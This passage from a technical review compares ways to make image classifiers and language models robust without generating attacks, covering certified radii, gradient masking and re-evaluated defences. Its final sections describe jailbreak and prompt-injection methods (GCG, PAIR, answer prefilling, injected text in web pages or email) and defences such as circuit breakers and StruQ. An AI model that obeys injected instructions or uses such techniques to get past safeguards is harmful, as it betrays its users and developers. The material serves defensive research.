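An image change of size r moves the scores by at most L × r. The attack therefore cannot succeed while L × r is less than m/√2, and the certified radius is

r = m / (√2 × L)

With a margin of m = 1 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.71. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the radius, because it multiplies both m and L by ten.

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) introduced a certificate of this kind and a training procedure that enlarges the certified radius. Some later accounts leave out the √2. For example, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius as m/L, which is correct if L limits how fast the margin itself changes but 41% too large if L limits how fast the whole list of scores changes, as it does here. The divisor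 also depends on the norm, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the theorem for general ℓp norms. With ℓ∞ distances for both images and scores, a score change of m/2 is enough to close the margin, so the radius is m/(2L).

The certificate takes little compute once L is known, because the scores from an ordinary forward pass give the margin and therefore the radius (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*). It is also deterministic, since it requires no sampling.

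A useful L is hard to find. Computing the exact L of a large network is intractable, so the usual approach is to calculate the most that each layer can stretch a distance and multiply the results to get an upper bound. Suppose the first layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, while the second does the reverse. Together they leave distances unchanged, so the true L is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With five such pairs in a row, the true L is still 1, but the product is 1,024, and the certified radius shrinks by the same factor. The product is exact only if each layer stretches most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most, which Johnson and Rim note is generally not the case. Zhang and colleagues call such bounds vacuous for ordinary trained networks.

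Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. The standard way is to restrict each layer to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input but preserve distances, and to use activation functions that never increase distances. Each layer then has a constant of 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. Training only has to find weights that give correct answers with large margins, without generating any attacks.

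These networks lose clean accuracy for two reasons. Some of the loss is unavoidable for any classifier with certified radii. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are 0.5 apart, their two radii cannot add up to more than 0.5, or some image between them would need both labels. The rest of the loss comes from limiting each layer separately. An ordinary network can amplify a faint feature that separates two similar breeds, even if a later layer shrinks the result again. A network with a limit on every layer cannot do this, even if the combined effect would have been harmless. According to Johnson and Rim, such a network is constrained more tightly than robustness requires, which reduces the range of functions it can represent.

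For years, Lipschitz networks were also hard to make large. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between 1 and 2 billion weights on ImageNet. Their method keeps the weight matrices orthogonal at every update. It also drops convolutions, the sliding filters common in image networks, and instead mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting parts of the internal image sideways. Shifting, like rotating, doesn't stretch distances. They report the best clean and certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. On full ImageNet, they improve certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1. The result suggests that size was part of the problem, although the comparison covers only other Lipschitz networks.

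### Carrying intervals through a network

Interval bounds also account for the worst case without a search for it. The method replaces each pixel value with the range it can take under an ℓ∞ budget and computes the resulting range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. Training can push these ranges apart. Each pass takes roughly twice as much computation as usual because it tracks two numbers per neuron instead of one.

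The ranges computed by the interval method tend to be too wide. For example, if two inputs are both 0.5 and the budget is 0.1, each can vary between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes their difference and sets negative results to zero, so its range is 0 to 0.2. Another computes their sum, which ranges from 0.8 to 1.2. If the next layer adds the two neurons, the interval method gives a range of 0.8 to 1.4. But the true maximum is 1.2, because the difference is largest when the second input is low and the sum is largest when it is high, so the two neurons can't reach their maximums together. If this is the score of a wrong class and the correct class always scores 1.3, the model is safe, but the method can't prove it because its computed maximum of 1.4 is above 1.3.

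Such errors accumulate over many layers. Training for tight intervals favours networks in which these errors stay small, which restricts what the network can learn, much as layer-by-layer Lipschitz limits do.

### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing needs no limit on the network at all. It puts an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, inside a voting procedure and proves something about the vote. For each input, the procedure works like this:

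1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value of every copy. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ.
2. Run the base classifier on all the copies.
3. Answer with the class that gets the most votes.
4. Use the vote count to find a value p such that the base classifier almost certainly picks this class on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies.
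5. If p is above one half, certify an ℓ2 radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations from its centre. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and 90% lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

The formula is easiest to understand when the base classifier's boundary is a plane, with correct answers on one side and wrong ones on the other. Suppose the image lies on the correct side, at a distance a from the plane. Noise pushes a copy across only if it moves the copy more than a towards the plane. The share of correct votes is therefore Φ(a/σ), and setting this equal to p gives a = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). An attacker who moves the image straight towards the plane must cover the whole distance a before the copies split evenly,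 and wins the vote only beyond that point. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a given p, no other base classifier can lose its majority over a shorter distance, so the flat boundary is the worst case.

The vote provides smoothing's proof of robustness, but the base classifier still has to recognise noisy images, so training usually adds noise too, which connects smoothing to the penalties above. Finlay and Oberman cite an older result that training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to penalising the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient, and they expect models trained in the two ways to be similarly robust.

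Choosing σ involves a trade-off. At σ = 1, the same p of 0.9 would give a radius of 1.28. But noise with σ = 1 is as large as the whole brightness range, so the base classifier will make more mistakes. If p falls to 0.74, the radius is back to 0.64, and if p falls further, the added noise makes the certificate worse. The vote also gives the wrong class for pictures that are hard to recognise under noise, which lowers clean accuracy.

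The proof is easy to state but takes a lot of computation to apply, because nobody knows p exactly. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the winner, the true share might be a little lower than 0.9. At a 0.1% risk of error, one can claim only that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius, and the table gives the largest one possible at σ = 0.5 with the same risk of error.

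| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Highest p that can be claimed | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Using a thousand times as many copies increases the radius by a factor of about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a smoothed prediction takes hundreds to thousands of forward passes and conclude that this rules out real-time use. Smoothing might still suit a moderation service that reviews uploads overnight, but it is too slow for a car. It adds computation for every input, nearly all of them harmless, whereas adversarial training adds computation only during training.

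### Smoothing with an off-the-shelf denoiser

The proof works for any base classifier, including one made of two existing models. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step, so it is also good at cleaning up a noisy photograph. An ordinary image classifier then labels the cleaned picture. The voting procedure treats the pair as a single base classifier, so the certificate still holds, and nobody has to train anything for robustness.

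*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes such a set-up for ImageNet, following a design by Carlini and others. It combines a published diffusion model for 256 by 256 pixel images with BEiT, a large pretrained classifier that gets 88.6% of clean images right. The noise levels were 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, at which a person would struggle to make out many of the pictures. The experiments used just 250 images, each from a different class, which suggests how much computation certification takes. With so few images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, so small differences between methods mean little.

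*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces some of the remaining errors to the denoiser, which estimates the noise imperfectly and so produces images slightly different from those the classifier was trained on. The paper proposes training the classifier to handle these estimation errors, and reports that this gives the best certified ℓ2 results to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

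The remedy trains the classifier with an adversarial objective aimed at the noise, so the classifier is no longer off-the-shelf and the method no longer clearly counts as attack-free. Adversarial training had already improved smoothing's certified accuracy in 2019. Smoothing works without attacks, but its record results have repeatedly come from adding them to training. LipNeXt is a better example of recent progress without attacks, and each of its certificates takes one forward pass instead of thousands.

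### What a certified radius covers

All these certificates apply only to the declared norm and radius. Zhang and colleagues, whose certificates concern detection and use the same margins, state that they make no claim about attackers who exceed the declared budget.

The choice of norm also matters. LipNeXt reports its largest ImageNet gain at an ℓ2 radius of 1, but the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to about 6.1 on a 224-by-224 image.

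Certificates also exist for other norms. Zhang and colleagues report that smoothing with Laplacian noise gives guarantees in the ℓ1 norm. For ℓ∞, they report that converting an ℓ2 radius can match the best results available. The best known way to use smoothing against ℓ∞ attacks is therefore to certify a large ℓ2 radius and accept that the converted radius will be smaller. Gradient penalties carry over between norms somewhat more easily. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found in experiments that a penalty designed for one norm also helped against attacks in others, though without a guarantee.

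Many harmless-looking changes far exceed all of these budgets. Suppose the left half of a 224-by-224 picture is black and the right half is white. Hardly anyone would notice if the boundary moved by one pixel, but this changes 224 pixels, or 672 colour values, by the full brightness range. That is an ℓ2 distance of about 26 and the largest possible ℓ∞ distance.

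## Why defences without generated attacks can look stronger than they are

Gradient penalties don't provide a certificate of robustness, so the evidence for them is that known attacks mostly failed. Most other attack-free training relies on the same kind of evidence. But an attack can fail because the model has no adversarial example within the budget or because the attack missed one that exists, and the robust accuracy is the same in both cases.

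### When the search fails

The argument for suspecting a missed example has four steps:

1. Without a certificate, the only way to learn how robust a model is is to attack it.
2. The strongest attacks usually follow the gradient of the loss, and they fail when the gradient doesn't lead towards the adversarial examples.
3. Adversarial training attacks the model on every batch, so its developers can see throughout training whether their attack still works. Attack-free training includes no such test, and a model can lose its useful gradients without anyone noticing.
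4. A high score for an attack-free defence may therefore come from a failed search.

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The defence makes attacks hard to find by gradient search, but the adversarial examples are still there.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examines several defences, including thermometer encoding, which can look stronger than it is because it removes the gradient but still lets small changes to an image alter the model's input. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.68 becomes six ones and four zeros, because it exceeds the first six of the thresholds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. A slightly larger or smaller value gets the same code, so the model's output doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Yet an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 can raise 0.68 to 0.711, which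 crosses the threshold at 0.7 and changes the code. If pixel values were spread evenly, the attacker could change the codes of roughly 60% of them.

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee useful gradients either. Single-step training can lose them through catastrophic overfitting. Thermometer encoding had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training that used an attack designed for the encoded values. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. The training attack ran on every batch but was too weak to expose the problem.

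The argument doesn't apply to certificates, because a proof doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for attacks. It also doesn't show that any particular attack-free defence is weak. That takes a successful attack, which is easy to check by confirming that the altered image is within the perturbation budget and that the model gets it wrong.

### Defensive distillation and the defences of 2018

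Defensive distillation was an early case. It trains a network to reproduce an earlier network's probabilities, dividing all class scores by a constant during training and removing the divisor afterwards. Suppose the divisor is 20 and the score for "cat" leads the score for "dog" by 5 after division, which gives "cat" a probability of about 99.3%. Removing the divisor raises the lead to 100 and lowers the probability of "dog" to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1. The loss and its gradient are then both zero.

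Removing distillation's temperature divisor at test time never changes which class scores highest, so it doesn't remove any adversarial examples. In *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, Lindqvist (2021) lists distillation among the defences that work by shrinking the gradient, and notes that Carlini and Wagner had defeated this kind of defence by 2016 with attack settings that keep the gradient from vanishing.

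Two years later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, within the budgets the developers had chosen. The table lists four of the seven, with the accuracy their developers reported under attack.

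| Defence | Dataset | Claimed | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, without adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing the image or rebuilding it from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Several developers had considered stronger attacks but ruled them out as impractical. The group behind random resizing called one such attack "computationally impossible", and the group behind PixelDefend thought computing gradients through their whole system would be too hard. Another group developed a network that switches off neurons at random, but tested it only with a one-step attack. Its accuracy fell to 0% under an attack that took the randomness into account.

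Athalye and colleagues object to counting the attacker's computing time as protection. If attacking one model takes ten seconds and attacking another takes one, the first is no more robust. This seems right for images, where an attacker can take as long as needed to prepare one picture and then use it many times.

The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training. PGD training had 47% robust accuracy, and a variant had 15% at about half the attack budget. The variant's developers had claimed only 16% because they had already tested it with a strong attack. These results fit the argument that adversarial training usefully tests a defence throughout training, but nine papers from one conference are a small sample, and the study left out the two defences that came with proofs.

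### A decoy for attackers who want the smallest change

Target Training tries to lead the attack to a harmless answer rather than hide the gradient. Every training image appears twice, once with its real label and once with a second label for the same class, so a network for ten classes has twenty outputs. A final layer adds each pair of outputs together, so "cat" and "second cat" both count as "cat". Some attacks search for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. Lindqvist's idea is that such an attack will move from "cat" to "second cat" after almost no change and stop there, leaving the final answer the same.

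The table gives Lindqvist's own results on CIFAR-10. The first two attacks, by Carlini and Wagner, search for the smallest change. PGD uses the whole budget of 8/255. Target Training needed no attacked images for the first two rows, but Lindqvist added PGD examples to the training for the third.

| Attack | Target Training | Adversarial training | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ℓ2 change | 84.8% | 22.8% | 8.5% |
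| Smallest ℓ∞ change | 21.3% | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| PGD | 7.1% | 76.2% | 10.9% |

The 84.8% looks surprisingly high, since the undefended network gets only 84.3% of clean images right. But the defence fails against the other two attacks, including one that also looks for the smallest change. Lindqvist blames the small network for the PGD result and expects larger networks to do better. The threat model is a more basic problem, because it limits the attacker to one kind of search. A real attacker can use any search to find an image within the budget that the model gets wrong.

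Lindqvist also ran what the paper calls an adaptive attack, under which accuracy against PGD was 76.3%. This attack generated images against the twenty outputs, without the final layer, and then tested them on the full model. Leaving out the final layer brings the decoy back, because the attack can "succeed" by moving a picture from "cat" to "second cat", which the full model counts as correct. This made the attack far weaker than the ordinary one. In another test, a search with ten times as many steps raised accuracy slightly, from 84.76% to 84.88%. Lindqvist presents this as a strength, but the longer search may have found nothing new because it was stuck.

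The adversarially trained baseline has a similar flaw. Its accuracy was 76.2% when PGD attacked it directly, but only 10.0% on images that PGD had made for the undefended network. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the direct attack must have missed most of the adversarial examples. The direct attack took seven steps and had no random start.

### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before classification. It uses a generative model trained on natural images to replace each input with a similar image that is more likely under the model. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. The classifier needs no robust training, so purification is attractive to anyone who already has a good classifier.

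PixelDefend searches within the perturbation budget for a more probable version of the input. Athalye and colleagues lowered its accuracy from 46% to 9% with an attack. They also combined PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier and found the combination no more robust than the classifier alone.

Defense-GAN, which its developers tested on handwritten digits, replaces the input with the closest image that a generator can produce. This would work if the generator could produce only images that the classifier gets right, but Athalye and colleagues found that it could also produce images that look like the original digit and fool the classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave such images unchanged and so offer no protection against them. The actual version searches imperfectly and alters even images that it should leave alone, which made it harder to attack. The attack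 on this version succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy, and the remaining robustness seems to have come from the errors in the search.

Newer systems add noise to the image and let a diffusion model remove it. The best-known, DiffPure, has a reported robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. That figure comes from AutoAttack-rand, a version of AutoAttack for models that make random choices. It runs two gradient attacks and averages each gradient over several random draws, because the gradient from a single draw can point the wrong way.

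Diffusion purification has two features that Athalye and colleagues identify as causes of masking. It makes random choices, and it feeds the output of one computation into the next many times, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. Both features make adversarial examples harder to find, so the true robust accuracy could be well below 71.29%, though neither proves that figure wrong. Unlike denoised smoothing, diffusion purification doesn't come with a certificate.

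### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence proposed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan in 2024, has better evidence behind it than most defences. It makes copies of the image at several resolutions, adds noise to each, and feeds them all into one network. Separate classifiers make predictions from several of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that a very confident layer counts no more than the others. It then subtracts each class's highest adjusted score from all of that class's adjusted scores, and takes the third-highest result for each class, so that a class can't win because of high scores from only one or two layers.

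Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* why the proposal raised hopes. Its claimed robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training and with a single forward pass per prediction. An attack that started from a blank image and targeted "cat" produced an image with cat-like features. Robust models tend to have this property, which also suggested that attacks could follow the gradient.

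The re-evaluation used the public training code, because the larger models behind the highest claims were not available. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model got 88.9% of clean images right and 61.8% under AutoAttack. The accuracy then fell as the attack improved:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, using images made for a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% |
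| The same, averaging over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with further adjustments | 11.3% |

Taking the better of two attacks for each image lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images per dataset, so the final CIFAR-10 figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, but this is much smaller than the CIFAR-10 drop of about 50 points.

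The largest drop came from removing CrossMax while generating the images. Images generated this way fooled the full model more often than images generated directly against it, so CrossMax had made adversarial examples harder to find. One likely reason is that the third-highest score depends on only a few layers, and a tiny change to the image can change which ones.

The cat-like features turned out to be weak evidence of robustness. Robust models often have gradients that make sense to people, but this model and an earlier defence called ME-Net had them too, and both proved to have little robustness.

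The first version of the re-evaluation reported even lower accuracy because a programming error allowed changes ten times as large as the budget. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. After Fort found the error, Zhang and colleagues produced a corrected version, for which they saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program. This is a simple precaution for anyone who claims to have broken a defence.

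### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

The most striking current claim for attack-free training comes from Habibi and colleagues, who call their method Oscillatory Predictive Learning. In September 2026 they reported that a randomised network trained this way reached 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack-rand, compared with 71.29% for DiffPure, a diffusion purification defence, under the same attack. Training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, 358 times fewer than the adversarially trained record holder on RobustBench. If the result is real, robustness takes much less computation than previously thought.

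*Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) introduced the network. Each neuron's output is an arrow of fixed length, called an oscillator, rather than the usual number. The arrows start in random directions, and at each step every arrow turns in response to the image and to the arrows around it. If an attack disturbs a few arrows, their neighbours are meant to pull them back. Habibi and colleagues first train this network to predict one altered view of a picture from another, using ordinary alterations such as cropping, and then train it on labels in the usual way.

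They tested the two ingredients separately. N is the number of dimensions in which an arrow can turn, so with N = 2 the arrow moves on a circle.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| Ordinary network with predictive training | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillators (N = 2) | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillators (N = 2) with predictive training | 86.81% | 76.63% |
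| Oscillators (N = 4) with predictive training | 92.06% | 0.03% |

Nearly all the robustness depends on the oscillators, and predictive training adds to it only when they are present. But the robustness disappears when the oscillators have four dimensions instead of two. Miyato and colleagues had already seen this in a related model, whose robust accuracy fell from 51.56% to 0.00%. They also found that robust accuracy fell from 64.9% to 0.1% when they left out a projection step that, by their account, only affects how far each oscillator turns.

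Habibi and colleagues suggest that when N = 2, the arrows lie on a circle and are so tightly coupled that an attack can't push individual features independently, whereas it can when N = 4. Gradient masking would also explain the collapse at N = 4. Miyato and colleagues show that the arrows fluctuate from step to step when N = 2, which could make the gradient unreliable. In that case, adversarial examples would be easier to find when N = 4, even if the network were no easier to fool. The ablations can't distinguish between these explanations because they use the same attack on every network.

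Miyato and colleagues trained ordinary networks on noisy images until their clean accuracy about matched the oscillator network's. They reached 22.3% and 25.5% robust accuracy, against 64.9% for the oscillator network. Either the oscillators add robustness that training with noise doesn't, or the attack is worse at finding the adversarial examples that exist for them.

The random starting directions probably don't explain why the attack fails, because a version of the network with a fixed start scored 76.81%, about the same as before. If so, any masking would have to come from the way the arrows turn.

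Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for masking. More PGD steps lowered accuracy steadily, from 79.80% with ten steps to 76.10% with a hundred, as one would expect if the gradient is informative. An attack that uses only queries did less damage than the gradient attacks, leaving accuracy at 81.81%, which also suggests that the gradient is not masked.

In the last check, attack images transferred from another model reduced accuracy more than direct attacks did, when they should have reduced it less. Images made for an ordinary ResNet-50 cut accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the result of AutoAttack-rand, which had full access to the model. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, transferred images cut accuracy to 78.52%, while direct PGD cut it to 82.11%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may reduce accuracy further.

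The transferred images put the upper limit on robust accuracy at 70.59%, so 76.63% is too high. The limit is slightly below DiffPure's 71.29% and clearly below the 73.71% of the best model on RobustBench. DiffPure might also lose accuracy under transferred images, so it isn't necessarily the better defence. The real figure could be much lower than 70.59%, because Habibi and colleagues averaged over at most 20 random draws, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept improving up to about 100. The paper also lists two further training runs with identical settings but robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, and doesn't explain the difference. No independent test seems to have appeared yet.

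Users who aren't attacking the network would still notice its lower clean accuracy. At 86.81%, it makes 1,319 errors on the 10,000 clean test images, compared with 632 for the record holder on RobustBench. But it classifies 82.61% of images with ordinary damage such as blur, frost and fog correctly, nearly two points more than the oscillators alone. Masking can't inflate that figure, because measuring it doesn't involve a search for attacks.

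### Signs of masking and tests that reveal it

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if an attack works properly.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker could have used the same images |
| A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack | Extra steps should help the search |
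| Random changes fool the model where a gradient attack fails | The gradient should find such changes more easily |
| A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful | Every change that was allowed before is still allowed |
| Some images survive an attack without any limit | The attacker could replace the picture entirely |

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the first sign in its developers' own tests, where accuracy fell to 67% on transferred images but only to 80% under the direct attack. Oscillatory Predictive Learning shows the same sign. Its developers kept the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 throughout, so they didn't report results for the last two checks against ℓ∞ attacks.

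A defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients, as Athalye and colleagues concede. Looking directly at the loss helps reveal the masking. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image for Ensemble Everything Everywhere and found a surface full of spikes, on which a gradient search soon gets stuck. When they held the random choices fixed, most of the spikes disappeared, which showed that the randomness was one of the causes.

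A test by Zimmermann and colleagues measures how much an attack misses. It keeps the defended network but retrains the last layer so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget. The original attack is then run on this modified network. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, it succeeded on only 60% of the images. This result would have been a clear warning before publication, and retraining a single layer takes little computation.

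*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises most existing tests for gradient masking because they give a yes-or-no answer, although masking is a matter of degree. It also notes that a defence may depend on masking even when its designers try to avoid it. It proposes several measures of how strongly a network masks its gradients, all of which take little computation. Developers could track such a measure during training, much as they track accuracy on held-out images to detect overfitting, and so check for masking without generating attacks.

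## Training language models to resist misuse without attack prompts

Developers of language models have a stronger reason than developers of image classifiers to train without generated attacks, because attacks on text take much longer to find. They worry about two kinds of misuse. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get a harmful answer that the developers trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has placed text in a web page, email or document to redirect a model that reads it. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted.

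### Why attacks on text are slow to generate

An attacker can change a pixel value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change "cat" by a similarly small amount and has to replace it with a different token. The attacker can use the gradient to find promising replacements, but has to run the model on each one to find out whether it helps. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

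Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known attack of this kind, searches for a string to add to the prompt. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports that this takes over 30 minutes per prompt. At that speed, generating 10,000 attack prompts would take about 5,000 hours on one machine, and adversarial training needs new ones as the weights change. The strings are also mostly gibberish, so training on them may do little to help a model resist a readable request in a new phrasing. Text attacks have no agreed limit on how much they can change the prompt, so no set of phrasings covers everything an attacker might try.

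### Generating attacks anyway

R2D2 is a version of the language model Mistral 7B that was adversarially trained on GCG strings generated during training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that GCG succeeded against R2D2 only 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the ordinary Mistral chat model. But PAIR, an attack in which another language model writes and rewrites the prompt, still succeeded against R2D2 59.9% of the time.

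A language model can also write the attacks used in training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, uses this method to teach GPT-5-Mini which instructions take priority. System instructions come first, followed by those of the application's developer, those of the user, and text returned by tools. Each training task contains a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checks whether the answer obeyed it. An attacker model writes a conflicting message and revises it in response to the current GPT-5-Mini's answers, up to a fixed number of tries. GPT-5-Mini is rewarded if it still obeys the high-priority instruction. The attacks get harder as the model improves, much as in adversarial training for images.

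To test the result, Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained model, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model.

Another way to generate attacks is to alter the model's internal states instead of its prompt. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can change by small amounts, as pixel values can. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes training models against these attacks, with every run taking less than 12 hours. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) says the approach made large-scale adversarial training practical for language models, but argues that the generated attacks cover too narrow a range of behaviour.

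### Circuit breakers

People can ask for bomb-making instructions in countless ways, but every successful attempt ends with the model writing them. Zou and colleagues therefore train on harmful outputs rather than on attacks. Their method, circuit breakers, changes the model's internal representation of harmful content, meaning the numbers it computes partway through the network. This is meant to stop the model from continuing once it starts to write something harmful.

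The training works like this:

1. Collect a set of harmful text. Zou and colleagues had a language model without safeguards write harmful requests and answers in many categories, and removed any that closely resembled their test questions.
2. Collect a set of text on which the model should behave as before. It contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.
3. Keep a frozen copy of the original model. Run each text through both the copy and the model in training, and record their representations.
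4. On harmful text, penalise the new representation for pointing in the same direction as the original one.
5. On the other text, penalise the new representation for moving away from the original one.

If h is the original representation and h′ the new one, the two penalties are

harmful text: L₁ = max(0, cos(h, h′))

other text: L₂ = ‖h − h′‖₂

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the original model represents a harmful sentence as (1, 0), and training has turned this to (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is then 0.6, so training keeps turning the representation. At (0, 1) the penalty reaches zero, and the max stops training from turning it further. If a harmless sentence turned from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), L₂ would be about 0.89, and training would pull the representation back.

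The total loss at step t of T is

α × (1 − t/2T) × L₁ + α × (t/2T) × L₂

where α is a constant. At the start nearly all the weight is on breaking the harmful representations, and by the end the two penalties count equally. Training took 150 steps of 16 examples, or 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

Llama 3, one of the two models in the experiments, already refused most harmful requests, so a request followed by a harmful answer might not trigger the internal state that training was meant to break. Zou and colleagues solved this by removing the requests and keeping only the harmful answers. They also added correct refusals to the set of text to preserve, to maintain the model's ability to refuse. When a circuit breaker triggers, the output may be incoherent instead of a polite refusal, because L₁ only moves the representation away from the harmful direction and doesn't specify a replacement.

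No step searches for an attack, so this is attack-free training as defined here. Attacks influenced it indirectly, because Zou and colleagues used prepared attack prompts to choose settings such as α.

| | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of plain harmful requests | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Success of GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
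| Success of PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Success when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average over plain requests and nine attacks | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

R2D2 resists GCG, the attack it was trained on, better than circuit breakers do, but it does much worse on average. Adversarial training may not have caused its low MT-Bench score, because the model had received only basic fine-tuning, without the further training that many chat models get.

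Circuit breakers also helped a model that reads images resist attacks. Images altered with 1,000 PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255 made the original model comply with 91.0% of harmful prompts, and the protected one with 14.3%. But circuit breakers don't solve the problem of adversarial examples for image classifiers. Zou and colleagues point out that no class label is harmful in itself, so a classifier has no harmful output to train on.

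### Teaching a model to ignore instructions in data

Misbehaviour is more clearly defined for prompt injection than for jailbreaking. The application marks which part of the prompt is the user's instruction and which is outside data, and the model should never follow instructions in the data.

*StruQ* (2024) trains models to ignore instructions in the data, using both clean examples and examples with a simulated injection. For example, the instruction might ask for a recipe, while the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The correct answer is an omelette recipe that ignores the yoga question. The injected question comes from another training example, so generating the attack only requires pasting one text after another.

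These injections mislead undefended models, so the method isn't strictly attack-free. It avoids only the search for the worst change in the min-max objective. The developer instead uses a fixed recipe to prepare every example before training starts.

StruQ's loss rewards only the correct answer. For a classifier with ten classes, raising the probability of the right class necessarily lowers the others. A language model has so many possible answers that the one about yoga can stay fairly likely. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers with a method called direct preference optimisation:

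loss = −log σ(β × (G − B))

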